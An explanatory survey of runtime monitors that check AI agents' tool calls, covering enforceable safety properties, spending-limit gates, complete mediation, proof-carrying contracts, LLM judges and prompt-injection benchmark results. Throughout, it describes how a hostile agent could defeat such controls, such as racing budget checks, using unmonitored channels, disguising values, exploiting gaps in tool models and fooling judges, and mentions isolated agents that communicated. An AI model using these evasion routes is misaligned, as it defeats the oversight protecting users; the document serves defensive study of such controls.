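An AI agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as an email account, a file system or a payment service. A monitor between the agent and its tools can check each call before it takes effect. Computer security researchers have studied such monitors for decades, usually assuming that the monitored program may be hostile. Their theorems therefore hold for every program, much as the safety filter theorem holds for every task policy.

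An assistant that books a family's trip might be allowed to spend at most €2,000. Whether a monitor can enforce that limit against a hostile assistant depends on what kind of rule the limit is, what the monitor can observe, and whether it models payments accurately.

### What a monitor can enforce by stopping a program

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) covers monitors that observe a program's steps and stop the program before a step that would break a rule. Firewalls and the access checks in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor has information about what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not about what it will do later or what it would have done with other inputs.

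This restricts the rules it can enforce. The monitor has to judge each run on its own, because it observes only one. It has to reject any history that breaks the rule, even if later steps might put things right, because the program could end before taking them. And it has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. Rules that fit these restrictions are called *safety properties*. If $P(\sigma)$ means that the run $\sigma$ obeys the rule and $\sigma_{\le i}$ is its first $i$ steps, then $P$ is a safety property when

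$$\neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \tau:\ \neg P(\sigma_{\le i}\,\tau),$$

where $\tau$ is any continuation. Every violation has a moment after which nothing can repair it. Schneider's theorem is that a monitor that can only stop a program enforces only safety properties.

The €2,000 limit is a safety property, since the first payment that takes total spending above it breaks the rule permanently. Staying out of a failure set is also a safety property. *Liveness* properties are different because they require that something good eventually happens. If a hotel must eventually confirm a booking, the confirmation could still come after any finite wait, so no finite history is enough to establish a violation. Schneider gives the example of a seller who has taken a customer's money. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything except delivering the service, but the seller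 can still stop without delivering it.

Monitors also can't enforce rules about information flow exactly, because a single run doesn't show whether a program has leaked a secret. Suppose a program prints 7 when a secret number is 7. Whether it leaked the secret depends on what it would have printed if the number had been 8. A monitor can only enforce a stricter rule, such as banning all messages after the program reads a private file, which blocks harmless messages too.

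| Rule | Does a violation show in one finite history? | Can a monitor enforce it by stopping the program? |
|---|---|---|
| No message after reading a private file | Yes | Yes |
| Every user eventually gets access | No | No |
| No user waits more than 100 steps | Yes | Yes, because no further steps occur |
| No user waits more than 100 seconds | Yes | No, because time goes on |
| The output reveals nothing about a secret | No | No, only a stricter rule |

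The rule about 100 seconds is a safety property, but no such monitor can enforce it, because a monitor can stop the program but cannot stop time from passing.

### Holding actions back, and actions that nobody can prevent

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can also suppress an action and perform it later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) calls such monitors *edit automata*. It requires them to be sound, meaning that the actions they let out always obey the rule, and transparent, meaning that they leave runs that already obey the rule essentially unchanged.

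Suppose every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. The history "pay" breaks this rule, but "pay, confirm" obeys it. A monitor that can only stop the program must either release the payment and risk that no confirmation follows, or block it even if the program would have confirmed it. An edit automaton withholds the payment until the program issues the confirmation, then releases both, so an unconfirmed payment never goes out.

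Ligatti and colleagues generalize this to *infinite renewal properties*, in which an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite prefixes are valid. For example, a run of payments and confirmations becomes valid again after each confirmation. They show how to build an edit automaton for any reasonable infinite renewal property. These properties include every safety property and some liveness properties.

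The method works only if the program can continue while the monitor holds its action. If the hotel confirms only after receiving the money, holding the payment also prevents the confirmation.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2013) separates actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. Clock ticks and bank fees are of the second kind. If the bank may charge the family's account a single fee of up to €20 at any moment, and the monitor allows payments up to a total of €2,000, the fee could raise the total to €2,020. To keep the total within €2,000, the monitor has to stop payments at €1,980 until the fee has been charged. In control theory, the fee is called a disturbance, and totals of up to €1,980 form the safe set.

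### Goals that a policy can postpone forever

Safety filters for machines can not only stop a program but also take over and steer the machine toward a goal, though this doesn't guarantee that the machine reaches it. The filter in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* blocks only actions that would make a goal unreachable, so a policy can put the goal off forever, as in the earlier example of the return to the dock.

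The guarantee therefore holds for every task policy only if, in addition, any run along which the requirement always remains achievable also fulfils it. Requirements in which every goal has a deadline meet this condition. For example, if the system has 60 steps to reach a place five steps away, the filter lets the policy idle for 55 steps and then takes over.

In a demonstration, a small drone had to reach a worksite within 50 steps and keep revisiting two places, among other requirements. The drone got stuck or crashed when its policy had no filter or only a collision filter, but it met all the requirements with a filter designed for the full set. The repeated visits had no deadline, so the guarantee that holds for every policy does not cover them, and a hostile policy might postpone them indefinitely.

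### A payment limit, from request to payment

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies a *gate*, a monitor that allows, blocks or replaces each of an agent's tool calls before it takes effect. A gate doesn't hold calls for later, and actions such as payments can't be undone, so the enforceable rules are again limited to safety properties. Ray proves that a gate with a given kind of memory can enforce a rule without ever interfering with an agent that obeys it if and only if the rule is a safety property that permits at least one run and the gate's memory is sufficient to recognize every permitted history. The theorem assumes that any outside facts the gate consults are correct.

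A spending limit needs very little memory. The gate stores the total $S$ spent so far, and when the agent proposes a payment of $m$, it checks whether

$$S + m \le 2000.$$

After payments of €900 and €800, the total is €1,700. The gate blocks a payment of €350, so the total stays at €1,700. If the agent splits the €350 into payments of €200 and €150, the gate allows the first and blocks the second. Neither the agent's reasons nor the order of its attempts makes a difference.

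Checking this sum and updating it must form one indivisible step. Otherwise, if the agent requests two payments of €300 at the same moment, both checks may read the total of €1,700 before either payment updates it. Both payments then pass, and the family has spent €2,300. The payment that the service carries out must also be the one that the gate approved, with the same amount and recipient.

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a specification from a security company, handles the second problem by tying approval to a single-use *grant* for one exact action. In each of 100 trials, Wu and colleagues' software received 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant, and exactly one succeeded. The trials show that an agent can't use one approval twice, but they don't show whether two different grants draw correctly on the same budget.

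The rule can also be too narrow. Ray's example limits the total paid to each recipient per day, using a trusted clock. With a limit of €500 and no overall cap, a hostile agent could spend €20,000 in one day without breaking the rule by paying €500 to each of forty recipients.

Software cannot always check rules for such mistakes. Ray proves that no program can always determine whether a set of rules ever forbids anything if the rules can use two counters that go up and down, and can respond when a counter reaches zero. A program can do this check with a reasonable amount of memory if the rules are written in a restricted language whose counters only go up. That language covers spending limits, quotas and bans on sending anything after the user withdraws permission, but not limits that credit refunds back to the budget.

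### What has to pass through the monitor

A limit on the payment tool fails if the agent can pay in some other way, for example by logging in to the bank's website or writing a program that does so. The monitor therefore needs *complete mediation*, which means that every action with an effect must pass through it. This is harder to achieve for software than for a robot with a fixed set of motors. Schneider warns that a system may contain many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and that a rule about messages has to cover them all.

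*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) states this premise explicitly. It considers agents that test a client's website for security flaws. These agents need to attack the client's systems but nobody else's. A *contract* lists the permitted targets, the allowed and forbidden kinds of action, budgets, and where findings may go. In the paper's example, the agent may make at most 10,000 requests, all to the client's domain and all of the two types that read pages.

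The monitor allows an action $e$ after a history $e_1,\dots,e_k$ only if it passes a check for each part of the contract. For the budget $B$, with $c$ as the cost of an action, the check is

$$c(e) + \sum_{j=1}^{k} c(e_j) \le B.$$

The theorem is that for any finite sequence of actions the agent proposes, the actions the monitor allows satisfy the contract. The proof is by induction. An empty history satisfies the contract, a blocked action adds nothing to the history, and an allowed action has just passed every check against the history. If a page on the client's site redirects the agent to another company's server, the monitor allows the request for the page and blocks the redirected request. It does this whether the agent was careless, was following instructions hidden in the page, or meant to attack the other company.

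The premises all concern the monitor's surroundings. Every action the contract covers must reach the monitor before it takes effect, and must not happen if the monitor refuses it. The software that turns raw activity into events must describe each action correctly, including any disclosure the contract restricts. This second premise can fail even when every action reaches the monitor. For example, a monitor deep in the operating system can detect an encrypted connection and its destination, but not whether the request inside reads or changes a page.

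The guarantee also doesn't cover the contents of permitted messages or the timing of actions, and either could leak information. Schneider's limit on information flow applies here too. David and colleagues checked the core proofs with the proof assistant Lean, but they report no tests with agents.

Engineers can't do without the monitor by inspecting every tool beforehand. A tool written in a general-purpose programming language might perform a forbidden action only if some calculation ends. A method that always determined whether such a tool is free of forbidden actions would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

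*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tries to secure complete mediation by putting the whole agent in a virtual machine. The agent's files, network connections and exchange with the user all pass through a monitor on the host computer. Tool calls and programs the agent writes itself reach the monitor in the same form, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding its declared tools.

A monitor between an agent and its tools can provide what Hempel and colleagues call *confinement*. Every outside effect goes through the monitor, none becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and a refused effect never becomes visible outside. This guarantee holds even for a fully hostile agent, provided that there are no other channels, the host and the monitor work correctly, and the company providing the language model doesn't cooperate with an attacker. The last assumption is necessary because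 the monitor lets the agent's traffic to that company through without deciding whether to allow it.

These assumptions need checking in practice, because the evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated had communicated with one another.

Wider coverage makes events harder to interpret. A monitor on the payment tool receives an amount and a recipient, but a monitor at the edge of the virtual machine receives a web request and must identify it as a €300 payment before it can apply the payment limit.

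### When the check needs a model of the tool

The gate described so far relies on the assumption that a payment of €300 costs €300. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) makes such assumptions explicit by giving each tool a *transition model*, which lists every state that a call might produce. With each call, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract will hold in all of those states. A program called the *Airlock* checks the proof and carries out the call only if the proof is valid. Finding a proof can be hard, but the untrusted agent does that work, and the Airlock only has to check the proof, which is easy.

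Let $C(s)$ mean that state $s$ satisfies the contract, let $v$ be the part of the state the agent can observe, and let $M(i,s,s')$ mean that a call with input $i$ may lead from state $s$ to state $s'$. For every active state $s$ that satisfies $C$ and looks like $v$ to the agent, the proof must show that

$$\exists s'\; M(i,s,s') \quad\text{and}\quad \forall s'\; \big(M(i,s,s') \Rightarrow C(s')\big).$$

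The second part requires every possible outcome to be acceptable, including states that occur while the call is still running. The first part excludes calls that the model doesn't cover. Without it, such a call would pass automatically because it has no modelled outcomes that could break the contract.

Ciliberto and colleagues use the example of a travel contract with a spending limit of €2,000, including fees. Suppose the agent has spent €1,700 and, under the model, a card payment of $m$ may cost up to 3% more than $m$. The agent then has to prove that $1700 + 1.03\,m \le 2000$. This is true only for payments of up to €291.26, so no valid proof exists for a larger payment. The agent can choose any combination of bookings, as long as it justifies each one when it makes it.

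The situation may change while the agent writes a proof, so the agent must prove that the call stays acceptable after a stated number of the Airlock's own control steps. Those steps serve as the fallback policy. Between calls, the Airlock can wait, repair a problem or end the contract.

The theorem is that the contract holds at every instant from its start until it closes, for any sequence of requests and proofs. It has four premises, none of which mentions the agent:

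- The checker accepts only valid proofs.
- The transition models include every state that the tools can really produce.
- The Airlock's control steps start the contract in an acceptable state and keep it acceptable between calls.
- The Airlock runs exactly as specified.

Ciliberto and colleagues formalized the system in Lean. They list no experiments with agents among the paper's contributions.

The models are the easiest premise for a hostile agent to exploit. Suppose the card company also charges a €2 fee per payment, which the model omits and which appears only on next month's statement. An honest assistant that makes four bookings overspends by at most €8. A hostile one can choose how often the fee applies, so it could make 2,000 payments of €1, each with a valid proof, and cost the family €6,000.

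The travel contract also shows how far a monitor can go towards enforcing a liveness property. The Airlock holds the agency's €300 fee for arranging the trip from the start. It pays the agency only on proof that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted, and it returns the money if the visa is refused or 30 days pass. Nobody can force the agency to do the work, but the agency can't collect the fee without doing it, and the family can't withhold the fee afterwards. Because the Airlock can't stop time from passing, it has to start closing the contract early enough to finish before the deadline.

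### When the rule needs judgement

Unlike "spend at most €2,000", which is a rule about numbers, "never email personal data to strangers" requires a judgement about meaning, which engineers usually leave to another language model. Ray analyses what a gate can guarantee when its judge makes mistakes.

Suppose a run has $H$ steps and the engineers accept a probability $\delta$ of a violation. They calibrate the judge on known violations so that it misses at most a share $\delta/H$ of them, using the conformal method that also sets safety margins for robots. If an attacker can change the text the judge reads enough to raise the miss rate by up to $\eta$, the guarantee weakens to

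$$P(\text{violation}) \le \min\{1,\ \delta + H\eta\}.$$

With 20 steps and a tolerance of 5%, the judge can miss at most one violation in 400. An attacker who raises the miss rate by one percentage point raises the limit from 5% to 25%, and an increase of five points leaves no guarantee. Engineers can compensate by calibrating more strictly, but only if they know a reliable upper limit on $\eta$ that is below $\delta/H$, which is 0.25% here.

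The measured effects were far larger. Ray added 16 tokens (short pieces of text) to what the judges read, and at a fixed threshold the miss rates of 8 out of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Even without an attacker, calibrating to a tolerance of 5% meant that all 23 judges had to block everything. At 10%, one of the better judges missed about 1% of violations but blocked 78% of harmless requests.

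Ray's formula covers an attacker who disguises an action, but only if the violations themselves resemble those used for calibration. A hostile agent can choose which violations to attempt, so it could favour the kind the judge misses most often. Similarly, a new robot policy can choose actions for which the old safety margin is too small.

Blocking also changes what the agent does next. In 949 test runs, a gate reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25% to 18%. In a paired comparison of 389 runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. Recordings of an agent without a gate therefore can't fully predict how it will behave with one.

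Hempel and colleagues reduce the number of judgements and postpone the difficult ones. Their monitor releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as a payment's recipient, come from a source the operator trusts, and if the recipient is allowed to receive any sensitive data the effect contains. It always refuses effects the operator has explicitly forbidden. It defers all others to a decision-maker, by default a second language model, which compares the effect with the user's task.

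While a decision is pending, the monitor can keep file changes in a temporary copy and hold back outgoing requests so that the agent can continue. This uses the extra power of edit automata. In one example, a web page tells the agent to install a small program in the user's project, which could be legitimate. The agent continues on the temporary copy, the program tries to send out a private key, and the monitor blocks it. With this new evidence, the decision-maker discards the program. The monitor can't postpone a decision this way when the agent needs a real response to continue, for instance when it requests a web page.

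Hempel and colleagues tested the system on three sets of simulated tasks in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In the third set, the attacker rewrites the instructions over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Test | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, Kairos | Tasks completed without an attack, no defence | Tasks completed without an attack, Kairos |
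|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A strict version that refused everything the fixed rules couldn't approve stopped about as many attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 42.7% of tasks. The second model therefore made the system much more useful with little measurable loss of security. During attacks on AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, however, the agent completed 37% of them with Kairos and 55% without a defence, because later steps often depended on effects that the monitor was holding.

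The benchmarks in these tests simulate their tools inside one program, so Hempel and colleagues tested the monitor without the virtual machine, using an adapter that passed it named tool calls. The results therefore measure the quality of the monitor's decisions when each action is already identified for it. The main agents in the table were also older models, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

The monitor's decisions depend on recognizing where a value came from, which is a more important limitation when the agent is hostile. Hempel and colleagues assume that the agent may follow an attacker's instructions completely but doesn't deliberately disguise values. If the agent does disguise them, the monitor may fail to recognize sensitive data. Against such an agent, they guarantee only confinement, which ensures that every effect reaches the monitor but not that the monitor decides correctly.

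A fixed payment limit caps the loss when the second model wrongly approves a payment. Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay a bill, and an attacker has changed the account number on it. The monitor defers the payment because the number came from the bill, not the user, but the second model may approve it because the user did ask for the bill to be paid. The attacks that still succeeded in the third test exploited tasks of this kind, in which the user delegates authority to a document. If the operator has also set a limit of €2,000, the second model can't override it, so the attacker can get at most that amount. Schneider shows that monitors in sequence enforce all their rules together, so a fallible model can add refusals to a reliable limit without weakening it.

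### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes extending this kind of checking to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts: a *world model* that describes how an AI system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* that states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. Ray counts current monitors for AI agents as instances of this programme.

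The argument for using proofs is that tests cover only the situations someone tries, and a capable system might behave differently when it is being tested. A proof covers every situation in the formal model, whatever the system intends. People also don't have to understand a powerful AI system's reasoning if they can check a proof about its output.

Critics accept that the proofs can be valid but doubt that they would establish much about the real world. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules, collecting accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard. Specifications can also be incomplete or wrong. Hempel and colleagues observe that people can rarely state in advance everything they intend, and Ciliberto and colleagues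 concede that enforcing a contract can't correct mistakes in what it specifies.

One reply is that a cautious world model is enough, meaning one that includes every outcome that can happen and perhaps some that can't. This works well for payments, since designers don't need to model the banking system to know that a charge can't exceed an enforced cap. It works much less well when outcomes depend on people. An email to a stranger could lead to almost anything, so a monitor using a cautious model would block it. Designers can avoid this by limiting the specification to what the agent sends and to whom, but then the proof doesn't cover the email's effects.

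Dalrymple and colleagues also allow the world model to represent uncertainty and the verifier to prove an upper bound on the probability of harm. This makes the proposal less brittle, but an adversarial policy can seek out the cases where the probabilities are wrong, as it can with other probabilistic guarantees.

Ciliberto and colleagues reply that, in practice, many contracts concern recurring operations such as payments, bookings and access to documents, so experts can review a model once and others can reuse it. They also point out that AI now finds formal proofs at scale, which removes much of the effort that used to make such methods impractical. Easier proofs don't make the model more accurate, though, and they also help a hostile agent justify more actions that are safe in the model but not in reality.

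Where no formula exists, their contracts rely on an appointed expert, possibly a language model, whose verdict counts as the truth. The travel contract requires every hotel to have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. An agent can't get a better rating by asking again about the same evidence, because the first answer stands. But the proof establishes only that the expert gave the rating, not that the hotel is good. A hotel that posts misleading photos could satisfy the contract even though the proof is correct.

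The critics' objection is therefore strongest where harm depends on biology, on other people or on the meaning of a text, and weakest where a trusted system records everything that matters, as with money and access rights. Even there, the model can be wrong, as with the missing €2 fee. If the fee appeared at once, comparing each outcome with the model would reveal the error after one payment, and the monitor could then block further payments. If the fee appeared only a month later, the hostile assistant would already have made all 2,000 payments.
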